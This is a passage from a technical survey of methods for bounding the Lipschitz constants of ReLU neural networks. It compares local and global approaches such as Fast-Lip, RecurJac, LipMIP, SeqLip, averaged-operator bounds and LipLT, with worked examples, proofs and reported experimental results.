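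$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

For neuron $b$ the upper line is $(x_1-x_2)/2+0.1$. Adding $a=x_1+x_2$ gives $1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.1$, which is at most 2.3 in the region. The tighter range makes no difference here, but in a deeper network narrower ranges can determine whether a neuron is always on or always off when intervals leave it uncertain.

### From Fast-Lip to branch and bound

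Weng and colleagues used these ranges in Fast-Lip, an algorithm that bounds each entry of the gradient separately. In the example, the gradient is $(2,0)$ if $b$ is on and $(1,1)$ if it is off. The largest possible entries are therefore 2 and 1, and the bound is the length of $(2,1)$, about 2.24. This is slightly too large because no single state of $b$ produces both entries.

Fast-Lip was still a large improvement on the norm product. On a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, it certified ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.012 on average, while the norm product certified only 0.00007. The gap was smaller for Euclidean perturbations, with averages of 0.27 and 0.10. Fast-Lin, a companion method that bounds the output directly without a Lipschitz constant, did better than both on this network, averaging 0.022 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.44 for Euclidean ones.

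Fast-Lip's bound loosens quickly with depth, because at each layer it replaces the exact derivatives with intervals and combines them as if they were independent. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids some of this looseness by using the signs of derivatives where they are known. Suppose the output increases with a certain neuron, and we want the largest possible derivative with respect to some input. However strongly the output depends on the neuron, the worst case is to have it on if the input's weight into it is positive, and off if the weight is negative. The algorithm fixes the neuron accordingly and folds its weights into the neighbouring layer, which leaves a shallower network to bound, and then repeats.

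On an adversarially trained four-layer digit classifier, RecurJac raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.042 to 0.074 for attacks aimed at the runner-up class. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the region until the bound stopped growing and held for all inputs. On each of their networks, this global bound was still orders of magnitude smaller than the norm product.

Jordan and Dimakis went further and computed local constants exactly in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their method, LipMIP, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable $m$ that is 0 or 1. If its pre-activation $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the constraints

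$$l(1-m)\le z\le um$$

force $z$ to be non-negative when $m=1$ and non-positive when $m=0$. Similar constraints describe the derivative as it passes back through the network. Because the input is also a variable, the solver considers only masks that some input in the region can produce. In the worst case it takes exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Sbihi and colleagues extend the formulation to the Euclidean norm with quadratic constraints, though they don't test it numerically.

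LipMIP made it possible to measure the error of faster methods. Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods on small networks with three hidden layers. One group of networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the regions were ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The other used synthetic data with ten inputs, and the region was the whole unit cube.

| Method | Overestimate, digits | Overestimate, synthetic data |
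|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | exact |
| LipMIP with fractional masks | 39% | 362% |
| Fast-Lip | 63% | 388% |
| Norm product | 213% | 997% |

On the digit networks, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average and Fast-Lip took 2 milliseconds. Allowing fractional masks turns the problem into a linear program, which took 0.2 seconds. Both fast methods were much less accurate on the unit cube, probably in part because fewer neurons are always on or always off over such a large region. The norm product bounds the global constant, so some of its error here comes from comparing it with a local constant.

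Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that exact methods stop being practical at tens of neurons. Their method computes upper bounds in the ℓ∞ norm and handles convolutional networks of practical size. It treats the Jacobian calculation as a second network attached to the original and propagates linear bounds through both. RecurJac is a special case that uses looser intervals wherever the sign of a derivative is unknown.

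If time remains, the method tightens its result by branch and bound. It picks an uncertain neuron, bounds the constant once with the neuron on and once with it off, and keeps the larger value. Splitting on $b$ in the example gives the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the bound falls from 2.24 to the exact value of 2. Each further split can double the number of cases, but stopping at any point leaves a valid bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead uses the region to narrow each neuron's range of slopes before solving a series of semidefinite programs.

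### A new bound for every region

A local bound doesn't apply to inputs outside its region. The example network has a local constant of 2 around $(1,1)$, but near $(0.3,-0.2)$ its output changes three times as fast. The bound also worsens as the region grows. If each input can vary by up to 0.75 around $(1,1)$, neurons $c$ and $q$ stay off and the bound is still 2. Beyond 0.75, $c$ is no longer certain to stay off, and the bound rises to 7.7. Beyond about 0.83, the intervals can't guarantee that $q$ stays off either, and the bound returns to the norm product of 17.3.

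A robustness certificate therefore has to fit inside the region used to compute it. Suppose $f$ is the gap between the top two class scores, which is 2 at $(1,1)$. The norm product certifies Euclidean perturbations up to $2/17.3\approx0.12$. The local bound of 2 would certify perturbations up to $2/2=1$, but it holds only within 0.75 of the point, so the certified radius is 0.75. On a slightly larger region, the local bound is 7.7, which certifies only $2/7.7\approx0.26$.

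Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the bound over growing radii. The output can change by at most $2\times0.75=1.5$ within radius 0.75, and by at most 7.7 per unit of distance just beyond it. This total bound reaches 2 at a radius of about 0.81, which is the new certified radius.

The computation has to be repeated for every input. For a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, the faster version of RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per local constant on one processor core. At that rate, computing one constant for each of 10,000 test images would take 29 hours, whereas the norm product needs to be computed only once because it applies to every input.

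## How does SeqLip use the alignment of singular vectors?

SeqLip is a global bound, so one computation covers every input. Scaman and Virmaux designed it to use the same masks as the all-masks bound but search one hidden layer at a time. A network with nine hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each has $2^{180}$ combinations of masks, or about $10^{54}$. Searching each layer separately takes $9\times2^{20}$ trials, or about 9 million.

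### Cutting the Jacobian between the masks

The singular value decomposition writes each weight matrix as $M_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$. The columns of $V_k$ are the right singular vectors, the columns of $U_k$ are the left singular vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values. With three weight matrices, the Jacobian formula becomes

$$M_3D_2M_2D_1M_1=U_3\,\big(\Sigma_3V_3^\top D_2U_2\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big)\big(\Sigma_2^{1/2}V_2^\top D_1U_1\Sigma_1\big)\,V_1^\top.$$

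Here $\Sigma_2^{1/2}$ contains the square roots of the singular values, so the two copies multiply back to $\Sigma_2$. The outer matrices $U_3$ and $V_1^\top$ preserve length and don't affect the norm. Each bracket contains a single mask, and the norm of the product is at most the product of the brackets' norms, so we can maximize each bracket over its own mask. For $K$ weight matrices this gives

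$$L(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{D_k}\big\|S_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top D_kU_kS_k\big\|,$$

where $S_k=\Sigma_k$ for the first and last layers and $S_k=\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ for the others.

The result is at most the norm product, because each bracket is at most $\|S_{k+1}\|\,\|S_k\|$ and the product of these limits includes each layer's norm once. The result is also at least the all-masks bound, and it equals that bound when there is one hidden layer, because there is nothing to cut.

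Each entry of a bracket pairs one left singular vector $u$ of layer $k$ with one right singular vector $v$ of layer $k+1$. The entry is $v\cdot D_ku$, scaled by the corresponding singular values (or their square roots). It is large only if both layers stretch these directions strongly and the mask $D_k$ can align them.

This is also why each inner layer's singular values have to be split between two brackets. If we gave all of $\Sigma_2$ to the bracket containing $D_2$, the other bracket would be $V_2^\top D_1U_1\Sigma_1$. Its norm with every neuron on is $\|M_1\|$, which does not depend on how the first two layers line up.

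### Two small examples

For two copies of the tent, the weight matrices are the column (2, −2), the merged matrix with rows (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the row (−1, −1). Their norms are $2\sqrt2$, 4 and $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 16, while the true constant is 4. Each matrix has only one nonzero singular value. At both masks, the vectors to line up are $u=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(-1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so

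$$v\cdot Du=\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}.$$

This is 0 with both neurons on and at most 1/2 in size, which requires one neuron on and one off. The two brackets are therefore

$$2\cdot2\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac12=2\sqrt2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt2\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12=\sqrt2,$$

and their product is 4, the exact value. With $r$ copies, $r$ masks each halve the norm product of $4^r$, and SeqLip gives the true constant $2^r$ at every depth.

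This depends on the weights. If we write the tent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, SeqLip gives $4^r$ because it allows the same unreachable masks as the all-masks bound.

Cutting the Jacobian can itself loosen the bound when layers have several singular values. For example, the matrix that sends $(a,b)$ to $(b,3a)$ has singular values 3 and 1. For a network of four such layers with ReLUs between them and no biases, the true constant and the all-masks bound are both 9, the norm product is 81, and SeqLip gives $9\sqrt3\approx15.6$. The first bracket is largest for a signal that layers 1 and 3 stretch by 3, and the last bracket is largest for one that layers 2 and 4 stretch by 3. SeqLip multiplies these two maxima, although no single signal attains both.

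SeqLip's error doesn't compound with depth in this example. With twenty layers, SeqLip gives about 102,000, which is still only $\sqrt3$ times the true constant of 59,000, while the norm product is 3.5 billion.

### The alignment theorem

Scaman and Virmaux prove how much SeqLip must improve on the norm product when one direction dominates each layer. Let $r_k$ be the ratio of the second singular value of $M_k$ to the first. Let $u_k$ be its first left singular vector and $v_{k+1}$ the first right singular vector of the next layer, and define the best alignment that a mask can achieve as

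$$c_k=\max_{D_k}|v_{k+1}\cdot D_ku_k|.$$

Then SeqLip is at most the norm product multiplied by

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\sqrt{(1-r_k-r_{k+1})\,c_k^2+r_k+r_{k+1}+r_kr_{k+1}}.$$

Separating each layer's first singular direction from all the others splits a bracket into four blocks. Relative to the two layers' largest singular values, the block that pairs the two first directions has size $c$ for a given mask. A mask never lengthens a vector, so if $D_ku_k$ has a component $c$ along $v_{k+1}$, its perpendicular part has length at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The squared norms of the two mixed blocks are therefore at most $r_k(1-c^2)$ and $r_{k+1}(1-c^2)$, and that of the remaining block is at most $r_kr_{k+1}$. The squared norm of a matrix is at most the sum of its blocks' squared norms, so adding the four terms gives the expression under the root.

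If the ratios are zero, the root is simply $c_k$. That is the case for the tent, where $c_k=1/2$.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the ratios grow. If they all equal $r$, the root is at least 1 once $r$ exceeds $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, however badly the first singular vectors are aligned. SeqLip may still improve on the norm product for such $r$, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Where the factor of 1/π comes from

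How well can a mask line up two random directions? Let $u$ and $v$ be independent random unit vectors with $n$ entries. The mask keeps or drops each term of the sum $\sum_iu_iv_i$, so the best mask keeps all the positive terms or all the negative ones. When $n$ is large, $\sqrt n\,u_i$ and $\sqrt n\,v_i$ behave like independent standard Gaussians $g$ and $h$. The sum of the positive terms then approaches the average of the positive part of $gh$:

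$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|g|\;\mathbb E|h|=\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32.$$

Without a mask, the positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, leaving a sum of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. In this setting, a ReLU layer can increase the alignment of the two directions, but only to about a third of its maximum.

If the ratios are negligible, each mask divides the norm product by about $\pi$. Five weight matrices have four masks between them, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about $\pi^4\approx97$. Scaman and Virmaux tested this on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer and random singular vectors, where every singular value after the first equaled $r$. For small $r$, SeqLip fell with depth at the predicted rate.

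They call this the best improvement one can hope for. It is the best only for random directions, since layers that rely on different neurons can have an alignment of zero. It is also hard to match in practice, because every layer must have a dominant singular value and the directions must be unrelated from one layer to the next. Raising the ratios from 0 to 0.1 reduces the guaranteed improvement for five matrices from 97-fold to 12-fold. In large random matrices, the two largest singular values nearly coincide, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. If every layer is square and has equal singular values, as an orthogonal matrix does, SeqLip equals the norm product, because leaving every neuron on scales all lengths by that product.

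Training may produce a dominant singular value and align the singular vectors at the same time, as it does in the linear networks that Ji and Telgarsky studied.

### The 2018 experiments

Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU perceptrons (plain networks of dense layers) with 20 neurons per layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random function of two variables. Because these networks had only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the largest Jacobian norm, which approximates the true constant well. They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and used AlexNet as a large example.

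The last column below gives the largest Jacobian norm that any search found. For the perceptrons it comes from the grid search, and for the convolutional networks from simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective.

| Network | Norm product | SeqLip | Improvement | Largest norm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 6.56 |
| Perceptron, 5 layers | 134 | 72.9 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
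| Perceptron, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 2.3 | 6.51 |
| Perceptron, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 7.8 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 86 (estimate) | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 790 | 335 (estimate) | 2.4 | 22.2 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 (estimate) | 3.3 | 43.6 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | $4.5\times10^6$ | $8.2\times10^5$ (estimate) | 5.4 | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | $3.62\times10^7$ | $5.45\times10^6$ (estimate) | 6.6 | none reported |

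The improvement grows with depth, but far more slowly than in the random-vector calculation. Spread evenly over the ReLU layers, it is a factor of 1.15 to 1.31 per layer, compared with $\pi\approx3.14$ in that calculation. For the ten-layer perceptron, the bound improves by a factor of 7.8, whereas the ideal case would give $\pi^9$, or about 30,000.

SeqLip also becomes looser with depth, going from about 3 times the grid value for the four-layer perceptron to 144 times for the ten-layer one. The norm product goes from 5 times the grid value to 1,126 times. The experiments don't show how much of SeqLip's remaining error comes from cutting the Jacobian and how much from unreachable masks.

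The gap is harder to judge for the convolutional networks because random search can miss the steepest regions. On the ten-layer perceptron, simulated annealing found a norm of 5.8, and the largest norm at any data point was 10.0, both well below the 17.1 found on the grid. The true constants of the convolutional networks may therefore be well above the values in the table.

Three NeurIPS reviewers recommended Scaman and Virmaux's paper, but their published reviews questioned how much SeqLip achieves. One pointed out that it tightens the bound by about one order of magnitude, while the norm product is probably too large by much more. Another considered the perceptrons too small, the convolutional networks too shallow and the AlexNet value still too large. This reviewer also objected that the submission claimed a tenfold improvement when the experiments showed at most a sixfold one. The arXiv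 version claims an improvement of up to eightfold, consistent with the result for the ten-layer perceptron. The third reviewer asked whether real data ever comes close to the worst case that a Lipschitz constant describes.

### Why the large-network values are only estimates

SeqLip is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if every maximization is exact or overestimates the maximum. Trying every mask is practical up to about 20 neurons per layer, and Scaman and Virmaux did this for the perceptrons. Each of AlexNet's hidden dense layers has 4,096 neurons, which gives $2^{4096}$ possible masks. Pintore and Després left SeqLip out of their comparison on convolutional networks because computing it would be impossible.

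For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a heuristic called Greedy SeqLip, which improves the mask by gradient ascent. The method can stop at a mask that no small change improves even though a very different mask is better. Consider

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

whose slope is 2 for positive $x$ and −3 for negative $x$. With mask entries $d_1$ and $d_2$, the slope formula is $2d_1-3d_2$. If the search starts with the first neuron on and the second off, the slope is 2, and turning the second neuron partly on makes the slope smaller. The search therefore stops and returns 2, but the true constant is 3.

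On the perceptrons, Greedy SeqLip was within 0.01 percent of the exact result. That is good evidence that it works on layers of 20 neurons, but it doesn't establish its accuracy on layers with thousands.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, found much larger errors. They built ReLU networks whose layers all have norm 1 and whose dominant directions are aligned. These directions have no negative entries after the first layer, so the ReLUs leave the signal unchanged. The true constant and the norm product are both 1, so SeqLip, which lies between them, is also 1.

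Their greedy optimizer rarely returned the correct value. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate masks, did better on small networks but got worse as the number of parameters grew. Piat and colleagues call both versions "false" upper bounds because their results are intended as upper bounds but not guaranteed to be.

The mask with every neuron on is already optimal for these networks, so a search that started there would have succeeded immediately. The failures therefore reflect the optimizer more than SeqLip itself. They come from single runs, but they show that a greedy search can fail even when the optimal mask is simple.

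SeqLip also requires a lot of computation for large layers, because it needs all the singular values and vectors of every layer, while the norm product needs only the largest singular value. To reduce the computation, Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer in the convolutional networks and AlexNet. Dropping the others removes rows and columns from the brackets, which can lower their norms but never raise them. In an extreme case, two layers each send $(a,b)$ to $(b,3a)$, and only the largest singular value of each is kept. The first layer's output then has only a second coordinate, while the second layer uses only the first coordinate of its input. A mask scales each coordinate separately, so the result is 0 for every mask, although the true constant is 3.

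One possible remedy is to bound the part that truncation discards, using the same block argument as in the proof of the alignment theorem. The published AlexNet figure does not include this correction. Scaman and Virmaux call the figure an "upper bound approximation", although their table for the convolutional networks lists Greedy SeqLip under upper bounds.

### Bounding each pair from above

Each bracket in SeqLip is the all-masks bound of a small network with one hidden layer, whose weight matrices are $U_kS_k$ and $S_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top$. Any method that bounds such networks from above would therefore make SeqLip a guaranteed upper bound.

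Wang and colleagues have such a method for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For these networks, the all-masks bound is the length of the longest vector $\sum_id_ia_i$, where $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight. Writing $d_i=(1+z_i)/2$ turns the choice of mask into a choice of signs $z_i=\pm1$, and the squared length contains products of these signs. The method replaces each sign with a unit vector in a higher-dimensional space and each product of signs with a dot product. This produces a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Signs are a special case of unit vectors, so the replacement cannot lower the maximum, and the result is still a valid upper bound.

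In the Euclidean norm, this gives the factor of about 1.25 mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Briët, Regev and Saket that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard for a closely related matrix norm.

The corresponding factor for ℓ∞ perturbations is below 1.783. In 2009, Raghavendra and Steurer showed that a similar hardness result for ℓ∞ follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain problems are to approximate.

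In experiments, the relaxation was much tighter than these guarantees. For a digit classifier with 16 hidden neurons, it gave an ℓ∞ bound of 185.2, compared with 175.2 from trying every mask and 578.5 from the norm product. With 256 hidden neurons, trying every mask was infeasible. The relaxation gave a bound of 425, compared with 2,697 from the norm product, and took 71 seconds to compute.

But SeqLip multiplies one such bound per hidden layer, so small overestimates compound. If each of the nine brackets in the ten-layer perceptron were 1.25 times too large, their product would be about 7.6 times too large, which is almost exactly the factor SeqLip gained. If each were 6 percent too large, as in the 16-neuron test, the product would be about 1.7 times too large. The 1.25 guarantee also applies only to brackets with a single output, and most of SeqLip's have several.

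*HiQ-Lip* formulates the pairwise problem for ℓ∞ perturbations as a search over signs suited to quantum hardware. Because current quantum machines are too small for the full problem, it first merges neurons into groups, solves the smaller problem, and then refines the answer neuron by neuron. In simulations it handled up to 256 neurons in a single hidden layer, and it treats deeper networks two consecutive layers at a time. The paper describes its results for one hidden layer as strict upper bounds, but also describes the method as heuristic. As with Greedy SeqLip, an approximate search can return a value below the true maximum, so its output alone does not guarantee an upper bound.

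*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduces LipSDP, a semidefinite program that also handles several hidden layers and outputs. It can bound small sub-networks separately and multiply the results. The product is still a guaranteed upper bound, and computing it doesn't require a search over masks.

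## How do averaged-operator bounds treat several layers together?

The averaged-operator bound, which Combettes and Pesquet introduced in 2019, uses only norms of products of neighbouring weight matrices, such as $\|M_2M_1\|$ and $\|M_3M_2M_1\|$. It therefore avoids SeqLip's search over masks, which is impractical for wide layers. When two layers are misaligned, $\|M_2M_1\|$ is smaller than $\|M_2\|\,\|M_1\|$, which lowers the bound.

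### Splitting ReLU in half

ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

The two halves add up to $x$ when $x$ is positive and cancel when it is negative. A mask splits in the same way. If $D$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, then $D=\frac12(I+Z)$, where $Z=2D-I$ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1, so $Z$ never makes a vector longer. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian formula becomes

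$$M_2DM_1=\tfrac12M_2M_1+\tfrac12M_2ZM_1.$$

The term $M_2M_1$ doesn't depend on the mask, so we can multiply the matrices before taking the norm. In the other term, the unknown $Z$ separates the matrices and we have to multiply their norms. This gives

$$L(f)\le\tfrac12\|M_2M_1\|+\tfrac12\|M_2\|\,\|M_1\|.$$

For the tent, the row (−1, −1) times the column (2, −2) is 0, and the product of their norms is 4. The bound is therefore $\frac12\cdot0+\frac12\cdot4=2$, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

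With three weight matrices there are two masks to split, which gives four terms:

$$M_3D_2M_2D_1M_1=\tfrac14\big(M_3M_2M_1+M_3M_2Z_1M_1+M_3Z_2M_2M_1+M_3Z_2M_2Z_1M_1\big).$$

Taking norms and separating the matrices wherever a $Z$ stands between them, we get

$$L(f)\le\tfrac14\big(\|M_3M_2M_1\|+\|M_3M_2\|\|M_1\|+\|M_3\|\|M_2M_1\|+\|M_3\|\|M_2\|\|M_1\|\big).$$

This short proof with masks comes from Pintore and Després, who point out that it works for every ℓp norm. The original proof is for the Euclidean norm but also covers activations that don't act on each entry separately.

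### Averaging weights and the general formula

An operator $R$ is averaged with weight $\alpha$ if

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Id}+\alpha Q$$

for some 1-Lipschitz map $Q$. A smaller weight means that more of the activation is linear, so we want the smallest $\alpha$ that works. For an activation that acts on each entry and has slopes from $a$ up to at most 1, where $a$ is the lowest slope, this is $(1-a)/2$. Combettes and Pesquet work out the weights for many activations:

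| Activation | Averaging weight |
|---|---|
| Identity (no activation) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs | 0.45 |
| ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | 0.5 |
| Swish, divided by 1.1 to make it 1-Lipschitz | 0.546 |
| Gaussian, $e^{-x^2}$ | 0.929 |
| Sine, absolute value, sorting | 1 |

For $K$ weight matrices, imagine making a choice at each of the $K-1$ activations. We either join the matrices on its two sides, with weight $1-\alpha_j$, or cut between them, with weight $\alpha_j$. The cuts divide the matrices into groups of neighbours. We multiply the matrices within each group, take the norm of each group, and multiply these norms to get a number $\pi_J$, where $J$ is the set of cuts. The averaged-operator bound is

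$$\theta_K=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,K-1\}}\Big(\prod_{j\in J}\alpha_j\prod_{j\notin J}(1-\alpha_j)\Big)\,\pi_J.$$

For ReLU every set of cuts has the same weight, $1/2^{K-1}$.

The general proof removes one activation at a time, starting from the output. The linear part of the last activation merges $M_K$ and $M_{K-1}$ into one matrix, leaving a network with one fewer layer. The other part contributes at most $\|M_K\|$ times the bound for the layers below. Applying the formula to both smaller networks and adding the results gives the formula for $K$ matrices.

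The proof doesn't use masks, so it also applies to the earlier network with positive weights, whose activation reflects the hidden vector, applies tanh and reflects the result back. For that network, the averaged-operator bound is 60.50, halfway between the linear network's norm of 54.72 and the norm product of 66.29. For the equivalent network with the reflections merged into the weights, the all-masks bound is 59.54.

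### Between the linear network and the norm product

The norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms. For every set of cuts, therefore,

$$\|M_K\cdots M_1\|\le\pi_J\le\|M_K\|\cdots\|M_1\|.$$

If we cut at each activation $j$ independently with probability $\alpha_j$, the weights in the formula are the probabilities of the possible sets of cuts. They add up to 1, so $\theta_K$ is an average of the numbers $\pi_J$ and lies between the same two limits. It reaches the lower limit when there are no activations. If every $\alpha_j$ is 1, only the set that cuts everywhere has nonzero weight, and $\theta_K$ is the norm product. The method therefore doesn't improve on the norm product for networks that use sorting or absolute values as activations.

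Adding a cut never lowers $\pi_J$, so the bound never falls when an averaging weight rises. For activations that act on each entry, the bound also stays above the all-masks bound, because the expansion holds for every choice of masks.

Combettes and Pesquet computed the averaged-operator bound for the same 1,000 random networks they used for the all-masks bound. The averaged-operator bound was 67 percent of the norm product on average and 51 percent in the best case. The all-masks bound averaged 45 percent, so grouping layers gave about three-fifths of the improvement that a full search over masks gave.

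In the Euclidean norm, the method does not improve on the product of layer norms if every layer is a multiple of a square orthogonal matrix, because the norm of any group of layers is then exactly the product of its layers' norms. SeqLip has the same limitation.

### A recursion instead of exponentially many terms

The formula has $2^{K-1}$ terms, or 524,288 for twenty layers. But many terms share the same norms, because each group is a run of consecutive layers and there are only $K(K+1)/2$ such runs, or 210 for twenty layers.

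To avoid writing out the sum, we sort the terms by the position of their last cut. Suppose the last cut is at activation $i$. The layers above it form one group, and all the ways of cutting the layers below it add up to $\theta_i$, the bound for the first $i$ layers. For ReLU this gives

$$\theta_k=\frac{\|M_k\cdots M_1\|}{2^{k-1}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\|M_k\cdots M_{i+1}\|}{2^{k-i}}\,\theta_i,\qquad\theta_1=\|M_1\|.$$

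With three layers, we compute $\theta_2=\frac12\|M_2M_1\|+\frac12\|M_2\|\theta_1$ and then $\theta_3=\frac14\|M_3M_2M_1\|+\frac14\|M_3M_2\|\theta_1+\frac12\|M_3\|\theta_2$. Substituting $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ returns the four terms above.

### The tent networks

For $r$ copies of the tent, with adjoining affine layers merged as before, the product of any two neighbouring weight matrices is zero. For example, the merged matrix with rows (−2, −2) and (2, 2) sends the input column (2, −2) to (0, 0). Every term that groups two or more layers is therefore zero, and only the term with each layer in its own group remains. That term is the norm product $4^r$ divided by $2^r$, so the bound equals the true constant, $2^r$.

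The result depends on the weights, as it does for SeqLip. With the tent written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, joining at an activation contributes a factor of 2 and cutting contributes a factor of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Averaging the two at each of the $r$ activations gives a bound of $(1+\sqrt{10})^r$, or about $4.16^r$, which is between the all-masks bound of $4^r$ and the norm product of about $6.3^r$.

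Rescaling neurons can loosen this bound too. Rescaling one of the original tent's hidden neurons by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, raises it from 2 to 10.1.

### At most a factor of two per activation layer

The term that cuts everywhere is the norm product divided by $2^{K-1}$, and no other term is negative. For ReLU, therefore,

$$\theta_K\ge\frac{\|M_K\|\cdots\|M_1\|}{2^{K-1}}.$$

The method can improve on the norm product by at most a factor of 2 per activation layer, however badly the layers are aligned, and the tent networks reach this limit.

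Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer perceptron whose norm product was 19,248. The averaged-operator bound can be at most $2^9$ times smaller, so it must be at least $19{,}248/2^9\approx38$. The largest Jacobian norm found on the grid was 17.1. For a plain network with fifty layers, the bound can improve on the norm product by a factor of at most $2^{49}$, or about $6\times10^{14}$, which is far smaller than the gap of 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh measured for ResNet50.

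Random layers fall well short of the limit. With He initialization, a product of $j$ wide square layers has a norm close to

$$2^{j/2}\sqrt{\frac{(j+1)^{j+1}}{j^j}}.$$

This is 2.8 for one layer and 5.2 for two, whereas the norm product for two is 8. For ten layers, the recursion with these norms gives a bound of about 5,100. This is about 6 times smaller than the norm product of 32,768, where a 512-fold improvement is possible. The bound still grows by a factor of about 2.3 with each layer.

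### LipLT and the loop transformation

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reached the same bound from control theory. Their method, LipLT, uses a loop transformation. If an activation's slopes lie between $a$ and $b$, it subtracts the middle slope $\mu=(a+b)/2$ and writes

$$\phi(x)=\mu x+\psi(x).$$

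The remainder $\psi$ has slopes between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, where $\delta=(b-a)/2$. For a plain network the recursion is

$$m_k=\mu^{k-1}\|M_k\cdots M_1\|+\delta\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mu^{k-1-i}\,\|M_k\cdots M_{i+1}\|\,m_i,\qquad m_1=\|M_1\|.$$

For ReLU, $\mu=\delta=\frac12$ and the remainder is $|x|/2$, so this is the recursion for $\theta_k$. An appendix to the LipLT paper proves the equality and presents the recursive form as an advantage over Combettes and Pesquet's sum, but Combettes and Pesquet had already published the recursion for any averaging weights. For plain ReLU networks, LipLT gives the same bound with an efficient implementation. LipLT also extends to layers with skip connections.

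LipLT is more convenient when the steepest slope isn't 1. The sigmoid's slopes lie between 0 and 1/4, so $\mu=\delta=\frac18$. With one hidden layer, LipLT's bound is a quarter of the one Combettes and Pesquet's formula gives with the sigmoid's averaging weight of 1/2. Their formula gives the same bound as LipLT if we write the sigmoid as a quarter of a steeper activation and move the factor of 1/4 into the next weight matrix.

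To prove that LipLT never exceeds the norm product, Fazlyab and colleagues transform one activation at a time, starting nearest the output. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices on the two sides of an activation. Before the transformation their contribution is $b\|A\|\|B\|$, and afterwards it is

$$\mu\|AB\|+\delta\|A\|\|B\|\le(\mu+\delta)\|A\|\|B\|=b\|A\|\|B\|.$$

Each step can therefore only lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

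They also show that the middle slope is the best one to subtract with one hidden layer. If we subtract a line of slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 from ReLU, the remainder's steepest slope is the larger of $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. For the tent this gives a bound of $4\max(\gamma,1-\gamma)$, which is smallest at $\gamma=\frac12$.

The bound's tightness depends on where the recursion bounds the signal. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a version that bounds the signal after each activation and multiplies by the next layer's norm separately. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that this version is never tighter than bounding the signal just before each activation. For two copies of the tent, the after-activation version gives 8, while $m_3$ is 4.

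### A refinement for unequal neurons

The earlier example has two hidden ReLUs with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 1 and 10. If both ReLUs now share a single input, the true Lipschitz constant is 20. In the Euclidean norm, the norm product is 101, and the averaged-operator bound is $\frac12(20+101)=60.5$.

For Euclidean length, Fazlyab and colleagues give a refinement that can correct this. We choose a diagonal matrix $T$ for which $\|M_2v\|^2\le v^\top Tv$ for every vector $v$. Since $Z$ only shrinks entries or flips their signs, it can't increase $v^\top Tv$, and so

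$$\|M_2ZM_1x\|^2\le(M_1x)^\top T(M_1x).$$

We can therefore replace $\|M_2\|\|M_1\|$ in the bound with the square root of $\|M_1^\top TM_1\|$. In the example, $T=\mathrm{diag}(2,200)$ meets the condition and makes this square root equal to 20, so the refined bound is $\frac12(20+20)=20$, which is exact. Choosing $T$ as a multiple of the identity gives the unrefined bound. Fazlyab and colleagues give formulas for other choices of $T$ but used the unrefined bound in their experiments.

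### Computing the norms on a GPU

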